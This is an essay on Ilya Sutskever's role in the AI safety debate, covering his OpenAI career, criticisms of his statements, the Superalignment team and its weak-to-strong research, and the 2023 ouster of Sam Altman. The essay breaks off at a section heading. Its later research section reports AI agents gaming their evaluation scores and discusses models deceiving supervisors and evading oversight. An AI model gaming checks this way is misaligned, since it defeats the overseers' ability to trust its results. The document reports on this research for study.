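# Ilya Sutskever's influence on the AI safety debate and the main criticisms of his record

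## Sutskever's rise at OpenAI and the charge of mysticism (2012 to mid-2023)

Ilya Sutskever (born 1986) is an Israeli-Canadian computer scientist who helped create modern deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which large networks of simple artificial neurons learn from examples. He co-founded OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, and was its chief scientist until 2024. In June 2024 he started Safe Superintelligence Inc. (SSI) with two partners, and he has run it since 2025. He is one of the most senior AI scientists to warn that the technology could escape human control. Because of his standing, engineers who had ignored this warning from philosophers took it more seriously from him.

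Sutskever's critics say that he talks about AI like a mystic, that he helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and then changed sides within days, and that his own work speeds up the race he warns about. The first complaint is the oldest and dates from his years at OpenAI.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people in nearly all fields. Alignment is the task of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers or users intend. Scaling, the idea most closely associated with Sutskever, means improving models by using more computing power, more data and larger networks.

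### The work behind his authority

Sutskever earned his doctorate at the University of Toronto under Geoffrey Hinton, who had worked on neural networks for decades while most of the field thought them a dead end. In 2012 he, Hinton and another student, Alex Krizhevsky, built AlexNet, a neural network that names the object in a photograph. They trained it on about 1.2 million labelled pictures, using two graphics cards made for video games, and entered it in that year's ImageNet contest. AlexNet's first five guesses included the right label for about 85% of the test pictures, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. Within a few years nearly everyone in computer vision had switched to neural networks.

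Few of AlexNet's components were new. Sutskever described it to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in March 2023 as "a new understanding of very old things". Researchers had long had neural networks and backpropagation, the procedure that adjusts a network's connections to reduce its errors, but they had not seen how much a big network trained this way could do.

Google bought the trio's small company and hired Sutskever. In 2014 he worked there with Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le on sequence-to-sequence learning, which uses two neural networks. The first processes a sentence word by word and converts it into a fixed-length list of numbers. The second converts that list, word by word, into a sentence in another language. The method translated English into French about as well as much more elaborate systems, with almost no linguistic knowledge built in.

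At the end of 2015 he left Google to help found OpenAI, then a nonprofit laboratory. Elon Musk, another founder, later called hiring him "the linchpin for OpenAI being successful" (Mollman, 2023, *Who is Ilya Sutskever*). At OpenAI Sutskever oversaw the research behind the GPT models, which learn by predicting the next token (a word or piece of a word) in huge amounts of text. The first, in 2018, had 117 million adjustable connections, and GPT-3, in 2020, had 175 billion. Google developed the underlying design, the transformer, and Sutskever's main contribution was his conviction that making it much bigger would produce better results. He also led the early research that became OpenAI's reasoning models, beginning with o1 in 2024. These models learn by trial and reward to write out long reasoning before they answer.

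Sutskever explained to Patel why a machine that predicts words should become intelligent, and this explanation is the core of his technical worldview. He argued that to predict text really well, a network has to capture what produced it, namely people with thoughts, feelings and ideas. A good enough predictor could then extrapolate to what a person of great wisdom and ability would do, even if no such person exists. The second step is more speculative than the first, and he said it would work only "to a pretty decent degree", but it is still an argument with premises that critics can dispute.

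### From open science to closed models

Sutskever was concerned about AI safety early on. On 2 January 2016, about three weeks after OpenAI was founded, he wrote to Musk, Altman and fellow co-founder Greg Brockman about a blog post on whether AI should be open. The post described the danger of a "hard takeoff", in which an AI improves so fast that nobody has time to respond. In the text reproduced by Internal Tech Emails, Sutskever argued that if a hard takeoff happens, and if a safe AI is harder to build than an unsafe one, then publishing everything makes it easy for someone unscrupulous with a great deal of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to its goal. He wrote that "open" meant everyone should share in the benefits of AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science".

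Musk answered "Yup". OpenAI (2024) published the exchange when Musk sued the company, in a post that lists Sutskever as an author. The body of the post ends the quotation just before a parenthesis. VentureBeat's *5 revealing details from OpenAI's emails with Elon Musk* includes the parenthesis, which says that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". The email makes a serious safety argument, but it also shows that Sutskever regarded openness partly as a way to attract staff, weeks after he and others had publicly promised that OpenAI would "freely collaborate".

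The change became public in March 2023 with GPT-4, whose technical report left out the model's size, its training data and how OpenAI had built it. Sutskever defended this to Vincent in *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*, published by the news site The Verge. "Flat out, we were wrong," he said of the old policy. He argued that if AGI was going to be unbelievably potent, it made no sense to give it away. The admission is a little odd given the 2016 email, since he had expected from the first month that the openness would end.

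He openly told Vincent that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side". He repeated the point at Stanford University in April, saying in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023) that the field was in a competitive phase and that safety would become the main reason once models were capable enough. He gave the example of an AI that could set up a biological research laboratory by itself, from the paperwork to hiring the technicians. Below a level like that, he thought open release was "a great thing" because it stops a few companies from holding all the power.

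Other researchers objected, also on safety grounds. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI, a data-exploration company, told Vincent that people cannot judge where a model will fail if they do not know what it was trained on. Jess Whittlestone of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, thought OpenAI had good reasons but said that companies should not make such decisions alone. Sutskever agreed that letting outsiders study models helps to develop safeguards, and pointed to the access OpenAI gave some academics. He also predicted that within a few years it would be "completely obvious to everyone" that open-sourcing AI was unwise. That prediction failed, as companies kept releasing the weights of strong models and OpenAI itself did so in August 2025.

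In the interview with Patel that same month, Sutskever gave the fullest account of his views on alignment at the time. He said researchers had a pretty good set of ideas for aligning current models, but he would not underestimate the difficulty of aligning models "that are actually smarter than us" and that can misrepresent their intentions. He doubted that anyone would find a single mathematical definition of alignment, and expected assurance to come from combining evidence from ordinary tests, deliberate attacks and inspection of the network's internals. He hoped in particular that a small, well-understood network could be used to study a large, poorly understood one. He thought that the more capable a model is, the more confident its makers should be before releasing it.

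In May 2023, Sutskever, Altman and Brockman publicly called for an international body, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, to inspect the most powerful AI projects. Eight days later, Sutskever signed a one-sentence statement calling for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published the statement, and Hinton, Altman and the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic also signed it. It contains no argument and no estimate of the risk, so Sutskever's signature shows only what he was willing to say in public.

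### The chant, the effigy and the bunker

Inside OpenAI he argued for the same beliefs in a different tone. The best-known stories about him come from journalists, and the reliability of each depends on its sourcing.

"Feel the AGI" was Sutskever's catchphrase. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in November 2023 that he led employees in chanting it at OpenAI's 2022 holiday party. Employees also made it into a reaction emoji for the company's chat system. Three employees who had worked with him told the reporters that he had begun to behave like a spiritual leader.

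The evidence for the effigy story is weaker. Business Insider's *OpenAI's Ilya Sutskever once burned a wooden effigy* (2023) relays The Atlantic's account, which came from two unnamed people "familiar with the event" who may not have witnessed it. In that account, for a leadership retreat earlier that year, Sutskever commissioned a wooden figure from a local artist to represent an "unaligned" AI. He then burned it to symbolise the company's commitment to building AI in humanity's interest.

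Sutskever's talk of a bunker first appeared in print in Hao's 2025 book *Empire of AI*. According to extracts in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, he was laying out plans to a group of new researchers in the summer of 2023 when he began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker". One of them interrupted to ask what bunker he meant. "We're definitely going to build a bunker before we release AGI," Sutskever replied, adding that going in would be optional. One unnamed researcher who was there described the meeting to Hao, and two other sources told her that Sutskever often mentioned such a bunker. Neither Sutskever nor OpenAI responded when Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) asked for comment for *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker*.

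Hao reported all three stories, so they are not independent evidence of Sutskever's personality. When the Atlantic article appeared, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that it drew on Hao's research for her book. Nobody has given a reason to doubt the stories, and Hao interviewed some 90 current and former employees, according to Hetzner and Ivanova.

The reported purpose of the bunker was also fairly worldly. It would protect the scientists who had built AGI, which governments would badly want. The idea may seem far-fetched, and the line about optional entry may have been a joke, but neither is religious. The religious description of Sutskever's beliefs came from a colleague, the researcher who told Hao that he belonged to a group who believed AGI would bring about "literally, a rapture". Hinton, who spoke to Hao on the record, supports the more modest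 claim that Sutskever by then believed AGI was imminent.

### The charge of mysticism

The public quarrel had started on 9 February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, when Sutskever posted a single sentence on Twitter: "it may be that today's large neural networks are slightly conscious". He did not define consciousness or give evidence.

Some of the best-known people in the field rejected the claim. Analytics India Magazine's *Is AI conscious already?* quoted two of them. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said that the claim was false even for small values of "slightly" and that consciousness would need a particular large-scale architecture that no current network had. Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award for work on reasoning under uncertainty, first wanted evidence of deep understanding of some domain. The Independent's *Artificial Intelligence networks may already be 'slightly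 conscious', claims expert* quoted Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London, who wrote that the networks were slightly conscious in the sense that a large field of wheat may be "slightly pasta". The comparison implies that even a large amount of the raw material for something does not amount to a little of the thing itself.

Al-Sibai's *Researchers Furious Over Claim That AI Is Already Conscious*, published on the news site Futurism, collected harsher reactions. Leon Derczynski of the IT University of Copenhagen compared the post to the claim that a teapot orbits the Sun, Bertrand Russell's illustration of why the burden of proof lies with the person making a claim. He added that the teapot claim was more reasonable, since we at least have good definitions of teapots. Toby Walsh of UNSW Sydney complained that after each such remark, it takes months of effort to bring the conversation back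 to realistic opportunities and threats. Jürgen Geuter, an independent writer on technology, suspected the post was "a sales pitch" for a startup that ran simple statistics on a large scale. Last Week in AI's *Neural nets are not "slightly conscious"* made the more practical complaint that popular articles were already citing the post as evidence that AI was becoming conscious.

Sutskever answered with another aphorism, "Ego is (mostly) the enemy," which did not explain his claim. Tamay Besiroglu, a researcher at MIT, defended him, and Futurism reported his view that the idea might not be so far-fetched. The philosopher David Chalmers addressed the question in a talk at a large machine-learning conference at the end of that year. MIT Technology Review's *Minds of machines* (2023) describes how he went through the features that various theories of consciousness require, asked which of them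 language models had, and concluded that the models of the day were probably not conscious but their successors might be. His conclusion is fairly close to a cautious reading of Sutskever's "it may be", but Chalmers gave reasons that others could dispute.

Critics extended the complaint about the post to the way people talk about AGI in general. In *The Myth of AGI* (2025), the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender cite Sutskever's chant as embodying "the mysticism around the term". They argue that AGI has no agreed definition, so each company can fit the word to its business. They also argue that because the word inspires awe, it draws public money and political favour towards those companies and away from ordinary social problems. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* adds that the people most vocal about existential risk have done as much as anyone to speed up the industry.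 The Nation's *How Sam Altman Ran Afoul of the Keepers of the AI Faith* describes the cautious and commercial wings of OpenAI as two parties within one church, both certain that AGI was coming.

*Sutskever refuses to answer the Q*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states the complaint about evidence most simply. It describes an interview that takes superintelligence for granted and moves on to the consequences after Sutskever declines to say how anyone would build it, and it asks what the public is supposed to make of that. The 2023 interview with Patel has the same gap. When asked what would come after the current kind of model, Sutskever said he hesitated to say precisely. He spoke more freely about life after AGI, saying that people might become "more enlightened" by talking to something like the best meditation teacher in history, and that some would choose to become part AI, which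 he found "very tempting". Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe'*, reports that he promised a recipe "for producing magic" that same month.

The charge that Sutskever's claims served OpenAI's interests is a weaker argument against his beliefs than it looks, because a claim can suit a company and also be true. It is a better reason to ask for evidence. The critics' strongest example is OpenAI's decision to withhold technical details of GPT-4, since safety concerns and commercial motives both favored secrecy. But Sutskever said plainly that the commercial motive was the larger one, which counts against the idea that he was using fear as cover.

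The evidence about Sutskever's habits of mind is mixed. In a November 2022 lecture, Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist who had joined OpenAI that year to work on safety, described their weekly calls. Aaronson would report on concrete projects, such as a hidden statistical watermark for machine-written text. Sutskever would encourage him, then say he really wanted the mathematical definition of goodness, or an account in terms of computational complexity of what it means for an AI to love humanity. These were requests for precise definitions, though a critic could still think he sounded like a guru. By the following March, as he told Patel, he had come to think a single mathematical definition unlikely.

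In March 2023, Altman told the podcaster Lex Fridman about a test for machine consciousness that he credited to Sutskever. Researchers would train a model on text with every mention of consciousness and subjective experience removed, then describe the experience to it and see whether it immediately recognised what they meant. The test would be very hard to run because human writing refers to inner life so often, and a clever model might work out the concept without having the experience. But it shows that Sutskever had considered what would count as evidence, contrary to the complaint that he never had.

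Employees turned Sutskever's slogan into an emoji, which suggests that they treated the rituals at least partly as a joke. The effigy can be read as a way to make executives remember a technical problem that sounds dull. Sutskever could still have been sincere, and the employees who called him a spiritual leader evidently did not think he was only joking.

His defenders mainly reply that he was right about scaling when many of his critics were not. The record supports them on the main point. He bet on large networks before 2012 and again with the GPT models, and both times the results exceeded what most specialists expected. He also made a specific prediction in March 2023, when Patel suggested to him that language models were bad at reasoning in several steps. Sutskever replied that they were bad at it only when they could not "think out loud", and that better models and dedicated training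 would fix the problem. Eighteen months later OpenAI released o1, which was trained in that way. On a qualifying exam for the American mathematics olympiad, it solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for its predecessor, GPT-4o. These results fit Sutskever's optimism much better than Geuter's "simple statistics".

Sutskever describes his record less flatteringly than his admirers do. He told Patel that he could not remember any concrete predictions from 2015, that he had mostly not wanted "to bet against deep learning", and that he had perhaps only 50% believed his boldest forecasts. Asked how large a share of the economy AI would be by 2030, he said that his error bars were on a logarithmic scale. He picked the right direction early and stuck to it, which is rare and useful, but his record is not a series of calibrated forecasts that would mean anyone has to trust his next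 one.

Success in forecasting what AI models can do also doesn't show that a claim about their consciousness is right. Scaling laws relate a model's size and training data to how well it predicts the next word. Sutskever warned Patel that even the link from next-word prediction to reasoning is "complicated", and there is no accepted link to experience. A model could pass every exam without resolving the objections that LeCun raised about architecture and Derczynski raised about definitions in 2022.

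Correct forecasts of capability bear more directly on risk. If AI had stalled at its 2015 level, nobody would need to worry about systems that outwit their supervisors, so each correct forecast removes one reason for dismissing the danger. But such forecasts do not show that these systems would have aims of their own, that they would hide those aims, or that methods that work on today's models would fail on stronger ones. None of these questions depends on consciousness, because a machine that misleads its makers is dangerous whether or not it feels anything. They have to be settled by experiment, and in 2023 hardly anyone had run the experiments. According to Hao, Sutskever was spending half his working time on safety by that summer, and in July OpenAI made him co-lead of a new team, Superalignment, to look for answers.

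## The Superalignment team and what became of its ideas (from July 2023)

On 5 July 2023 OpenAI gave Sutskever and Jan Leike, its head of alignment, a new team and four years to work out how to align AI systems much smarter than people. In OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), the two men wrote that superintelligence might arrive within the decade and could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", and that OpenAI had no way of controlling it. Sutskever made the problem his main research focus, and the company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over the four years.

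### Why human feedback may fail

OpenAI had taught ChatGPT to follow instructions mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare answers to the same question and say which is better. Developers use these choices to train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer a person would prefer. They then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

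All of this depends on people being able to recognize good work. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023), the team's best-known paper, gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. A human reviewer could not tell whether the code does what the user asked, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant has described it honestly. If the reviewer approves code with a hidden flaw, training rewards the flaw. Over time the assistant may learn to produce whatever the reviewer will approve, including bad work that the reviewer can't distinguish from good.

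The worry behind the Superalignment team is older than OpenAI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, had argued since the early 2000s that a machine smarter than its makers would not share their aims by default, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Paul Christiano, who led alignment at OpenAI before Leike, helped invent training from human feedback, then spent years working on what could replace it once people could no longer judge a model's work. One of his proposals was to align a model only slightly smarter than people, use it to help align a smarter one, and so on.

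### The plan and its authors

Leike and Sutskever adopted a version of that proposal. They wanted to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher", run it on vast amounts of computing power, and have it align stronger systems step by step. To train it on tasks that people cannot judge, they would use other AI systems to help with the judging. Automated tools would search its behaviour and internals for problems. The team would also deliberately train misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them. The plan did not call for the mathematical definition of goodness that Sutskever had asked Scott Aaronson for the year before.

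Leike put the deadline at mid-2027 in a podcast interview that month, AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023). He and Sutskever defined a "solution" as evidence and arguments good enough to convince other machine learning and safety researchers. If the team fell short, they hoped its findings would at least help everyone else plan.

Much of this was Leike's work. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023) notes that his earlier team at OpenAI had already made training AI to do alignment research one of its three lines of work, and that most of its members moved to the new team. Sutskever brought his time and his reputation. The announcement was also a recruitment notice, with the line "this is your time to make the switch" addressed to successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment. That appeal carried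 more weight from a co-author of AlexNet than it would have from someone outside machine learning. In December 2023 OpenAI added $10 million in grants for outside researchers and graduate students, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google.

### The weak-to-strong experiment

Because nobody had a superhuman model, Burns and colleagues tested their ideas on a small-scale version of the problem. They used a weak model in place of the human supervisor and a much stronger one in place of the superhuman AI.

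The researchers first trained a small model, the teacher, on correct answers to a task. It became competent but still made mistakes when it labelled new examples. They then trained a large model, the student, on those labels alone. They also trained another copy of the large model on the correct answers to find the best score it could reach, which they called the strong ceiling. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and training the largest took about ten million times as much computing power as training the smallest. In the most widely quoted comparison, a model about as capable as GPT-2, which was released in 2019, taught GPT-4.

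They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) / (strong ceiling score − weak score)

If the teacher scores 60, the student 75 and the ceiling is 90, the student has gained 15 of a possible 30 points, so the PGR is 50%. A student no better than its teacher gets 0%, and one that does as well as a student trained on the correct answers gets 100%.

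The students nearly always outperformed their teachers, even though they were trained to copy the teachers' labels, mistakes included. The team's explanation was that a strong model has already learned the relevant concepts in its earlier training, so even faulty labels are enough to indicate which concept the task requires. In support of this, the team found that larger students copied fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did.

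The share of the gap that the students closed depended heavily on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, covering such things as ethics, common sense and the mood of a text, GPT-4 with a GPT-2-level teacher typically recovered about half. With the weakest teacher it recovered about 25%. A simple extra term in the training objective, which rewarded the student for keeping a confident answer when it disagreed with a label, raised that to nearly 80%.

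In the second task, the models had to find the best move in chess puzzles. Recovery was almost zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 40% when teacher and student were close in size. Going in small steps, with each model teaching a slightly larger one, helped on this task.

The third task was reward modelling, in which a model predicts which of two ChatGPT answers a person would prefer. Students did worst on this task, usually recovering only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. Training them first on the text of the conversations, without the human preferences, raised the share recovered by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points. Reward modelling matters most of the three for alignment, because developers use reward models to shape how an assistant behaves. Burns and colleagues concluded that ordinary human feedback will probably work badly on superhuman models unless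 researchers add something to it.

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" also gives two reasons why its better results might be too optimistic. Future models will be very good at predicting what people say, so they may easily copy human errors, whereas GPT-4 had never learned to imitate a small language model. GPT-4 had also read a great deal of human writing on subjects like those in the tests, so the experiments drew out knowledge that people had already put into words. A superhuman model's most important knowledge might not appear in any text. A side experiment partly addresses the second concern. AlexNet labeled pictures for a stronger vision model that had seen no labels during its original training, and the stronger model again did much better than AlexNet.

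A third difference, which seems at least as serious, is that the student models in these experiments had no reason to mislead anyone. The results therefore apply to a supervisor that knows too little and a model that is hard to teach, not to a model that deceives its supervisor. In a footnote to the July announcement, Leike and Sutskever had listed the assumption that models would be unable to detect and undermine their own supervision among those that might fail.

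### The end of the team

On 14 May 2024, Sutskever announced that he was leaving OpenAI. Leike followed within hours, with a post that said only "I resigned". Two days later, he explained why in posts that Popular Science's *OpenAI dissolved its team dedicated to preventing rogue AI* quotes. He said that a long-running disagreement with OpenAI's leaders over the company's priorities had come to "a breaking point", that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products", and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Goldman (2024) records his sign-off to his former colleagues: "Learn to feel the AGI." Sutskever's slogan had been chanted at a holiday party, but Leike used it more soberly, to mean that they should act with the gravity their work deserved.

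OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 and moved its members to other groups. The following week, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that, according to half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, it had never received anything close to the promised 20%. They said the team drew on the company's ordinary quarterly budget and managers routinely refused its requests for extra graphics processors. They also said it published the weak-to-strong paper but could not pursue its more ambitious ideas. The New Yorker later estimated, according to Tech Brew, that the team got only about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's computing power, on the oldest hardware.

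All of Kahn's sources were anonymous, but they agreed on this point, and Leike had made the same complaint under his own name. The promise was vague. One source told Kahn that nobody ever said whether it meant an equal share each year, or 1% or 2% for the first three years and most of the rest in the fourth. If it meant the second, OpenAI had not yet broken its promise when it dissolved the team it had made the promise to. OpenAI did not answer Kahn's request for comment.

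Sutskever's part in the failure is awkward for his defenders. Kahn's sources said that after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, Sutskever had no access to the team's work and no role in directing it. They also said he had been the only member with enough influence to win arguments over computing power. Five of them thought the team's shortage of computing power got worse after that month, while another said it had been a problem from the start. So the programme depended on Sutskever's standing inside the company, which he lost less than five months after the programme began.

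Altman and Greg Brockman replied to Leike publicly, thanking him and agreeing that OpenAI had to keep raising its safety work to match the stakes of each new model. They wanted to rely more on rigorous testing of models under development and less on theories about how to make future ones safe. OpenAI also presented the reorganisation as a way to bring alignment researchers into the main research group. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took that argument seriously but still thought critics had good reason to doubt that the new structure would put safety first. Having safety researchers work beside the people who build the models has some merit, but it doesn't explain why the separate team was short of processors while it existed. By late August, Collin Burns, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Jeffrey Wu, three of the paper's main authors, had left, according to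 Fortune (2024).

### What outlived the team

The word "superalignment", short for "superintelligence alignment", spread from OpenAI's July 2023 announcement. It is unclear whether Sutskever, Leike or a colleague coined it. Within a year and a half, other researchers were using it as the name of a field. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) gives the field's main problems as weak-to-strong generalization, scalable oversight (using AI to help people supervise AI) and evaluation, a list close to the one in the announcement. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Scalable Oversight and Ensemble Learning* (2024) follows OpenAI's scheme and tries to improve the supervision by combining several weak teachers and giving them AI assistants.

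*AI Alignment* (2023), a long survey later extended to cover the experiment, calls it "a valuable analogy" for supervising superhuman systems. The survey adds that the effect is hard to verify when people do not know the right answer, which is when the method is meant to be used.

Theorists have since worked out when the effect should occur. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the student's error is smaller than the teacher's by at least the amount the two disagree. This fits what Burns and colleagues saw when they rewarded GPT-4 for trusting its own judgement. The paper also shows that too much training on the teacher's labels makes the student worse, and that the teacher must be fairly accurate and estimate its own uncertainty realistically. A person judging work far beyond human ability may not meet either condition.

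Researchers at another company took up both the team's experiment and its larger plan, which is better evidence of influence than the modest evidence of a popular word and many citations. Leike and Kirchner moved to Anthropic, and in April 2026 they co-authored a study that combined the experiment with the plan. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, gave the weak-to-strong problem to nine copies of the language model Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could propose ideas, run experiments, submit its results for a PGR score and read what the others had found.

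The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people prefer, the kind of task on which the 2023 team had done worst. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 23%. The Claude agents reached 97% in five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. One of their methods estimated how likely the weak teacher was to be wrong on each example, weighed this against the strong model's own initial prediction, and retrained the strong model on the corrected labels.

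The 97% somewhat overstates the advance, because the agents could submit unlimited attempts and were in effect tuning their methods to the test. On new material, which is a better test, the best method recovered 94% of the gap in checking mathematics and 47% in checking computer code. The second best recovered 75% in mathematics and made the code results worse. Both models were also small. When the researchers tried the label-correcting method on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, the improvement was half a point, too small to distinguish from chance.

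### Can an untrusted AI do alignment research?

Critics raised the main objection to the plan as soon as OpenAI announced it. An AI able to solve alignment would have to be very capable, and its makers would have to trust it not to produce subtly bad work. But if they knew how to make such a system trustworthy, they would already have solved most of the problem. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that people cannot check the outputs that would matter most. In *OpenAI Launches Superalignment Taskforce*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed OpenAI's commitment as real and meaningful, but was "deeply, deeply skeptical" of the plan and could not see how it made the hard parts of the problem easier.

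Leike replied that each generation of researchers, human or artificial, only has to align a slightly more capable next one, so nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. The first automated researcher would be roughly as able as a person, so people could still review its work. He also thought that judging research is usually much easier than coming up with it.

The disagreement depends on that last claim, and the 2026 experiments give some support to both sides. Wen and colleagues say that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than devising such methods would have, which supports Leike. But the agents cheated. In the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct and told the strong model to choose it, ignoring the teacher. Others ran the computer code they were meant to judge, or changed one prediction at a time and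 watched the score to work out the hidden answers. The researchers caught and disqualified these entries, but none of them had predicted the tricks, and when they patched the set-up the agents found new ones. The researchers could recognise the cheating because they knew the right answers, which they often would not with a truly superhuman system.

A second study came closer to real alignment work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had Claude agents train other models to avoid ten known faults, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. On deception they averaged 85%, compared with 20% for six experienced safety researchers, though only the agents could revise their proposals after seeing results.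 A monitoring model found attempts to cheat in 2.4% of about 1,600 runs.

Anthropic then tried having a weaker model align a stronger one, the step on which the whole 2023 plan depends. It asked Claude Sonnet 5 to fix an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. Sonnet closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score in 60 hours, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is the most direct support so far for Leike's step-by-step argument. However, the test covered only faults that researchers already know how to measure, and Anthropic did not check whether the improvement survives extensive further training on other tasks.

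Chen and colleagues chose such faults partly because work on them is safer to automate. They cite an argument by Bowkis and colleagues that an automated researcher is dangerous on work that people judge badly, because its errors can go unnoticed. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, similarly separates running experiments and training particular models from conceptual research, which includes deciding what to aim for and how to measure it. The Anthropic studies automate much of the experimentation and training, but people still chose the problems and designed the scores. Wen and colleagues expect designing good tests to become the main bottleneck.

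OpenAI also kept the idea after dissolving the team. Jakub Pachocki, who succeeded Sutskever as chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that the company was prioritizing automated alignment research over improving its models at mathematics. Mowshowitz (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, reads him as ultimately counting on automated researchers to solve alignment. Mowshowitz also points to a difficulty with building them: an AI able to do alignment research looks very much like one able to improve itself. Any laboratory that builds the first is well on the way to building the second, and competition pushes it to use the system for both.

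Christiano, whose earlier work the plan drew on, joined OpenAI's board in 2026. That November he told Patel there was perhaps a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers did not slow down. According to Patel's summary in *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control, and the remaining hope is that AIs will find the solution themselves while rapidly becoming more capable. Leike and Sutskever had wanted to solve the problem before that point.

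## The removal of Sam Altman and the charge of inconsistency (November 2023, with testimony to 2026)

In the autumn of 2023, a few months after he began co-leading the Superalignment team, Sutskever sent three of OpenAI's directors a 52-page memo about Sam Altman's conduct. The board fired Altman on Friday 17 November. By Monday Sutskever had said publicly that he regretted it and had joined the staff demanding Altman's return. Altman was back in charge within five days of the firing.

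For two years, outsiders had to judge Sutskever's part in Altman's removal mostly from leaks. The people involved then testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Greg Brockman of betraying OpenAI's nonprofit purpose. Sutskever gave a deposition on 1 October 2025 and testified in court on 11 May 2026.

### The memo and the vote

A nonprofit board controlled the for-profit company that sold ChatGPT, and the directors' first duty was to OpenAI's mission of building AGI that benefits humanity. Three of the six directors worked at OpenAI, namely Altman, Brockman (the chair) and Sutskever. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur.

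According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever had considered removing Altman for at least a year. He had not thought it feasible while most directors were friendly with Altman, but several of them left the board in 2023. Toner said in video evidence that the decision began when Sutskever came forward with his concerns (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'*, Associated Press). After some discussion, either D'Angelo or the three independent directors together asked Sutskever for supporting screenshots.

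Sutskever wrote on the first page of his memo that Altman showed "a consistent pattern of lying", undermined his executives and set them against one another. He thought the right response was "Termination". He sent the memo using a form of disappearing email because he feared a leak, and kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to stop the discussions. He also sent the directors a similar memo about Brockman.

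The board voted 4–0 to fire Altman, relying partly on the memo, as Piedmont Exedra (2026) reported from the trial. Sutskever told him on a video call. The public announcement said only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. The board also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned from the company that day.

### The staff revolt

Sutskever testified that he had expected employees not to "feel strongly either way", but they did. The directors would not tell them what Altman had supposedly lied about, and *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman* describes a meeting at which executives threatened to quit unless the board explained itself or resigned within 30 minutes. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and now interim chief executive, tried to bring Altman back. The board replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the video site Twitch. Microsoft, which had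 invested $13 billion in OpenAI, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him.

More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and reinstated Altman. Sutskever signed it on Monday 20 November. That morning he had posted that he deeply regretted his "participation in the board's actions" and would do everything he could to reunite the company. Hetzner and Ivanova (2023), in *Ilya Sutskever, the OpenAI cofounder who helped oust CEO Sam Altman*, noted the strange result that he was threatening to quit unless a board he still belonged to resigned.

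Sutskever then voted with the other directors to reinstate Altman. He, Toner and McCauley lost their seats, while D'Angelo stayed on a new board with Bret Taylor, a software executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman wrote that he had "zero ill will" towards Sutskever and hoped they could keep working together, according to Futurism's *Et Tu, Ilya?*.

Sutskever remained on the payroll for six months without returning to his old role. In his farewell post on 14 May 2024, he wrote that he was "confident that OpenAI will build AGI that is both safe and beneficial" under Altman, Brockman, Murati and Jakub Pachocki, his successor. Jan Leike resigned the same day and, within the week, accused the company of neglecting safety.

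### Why he changed sides

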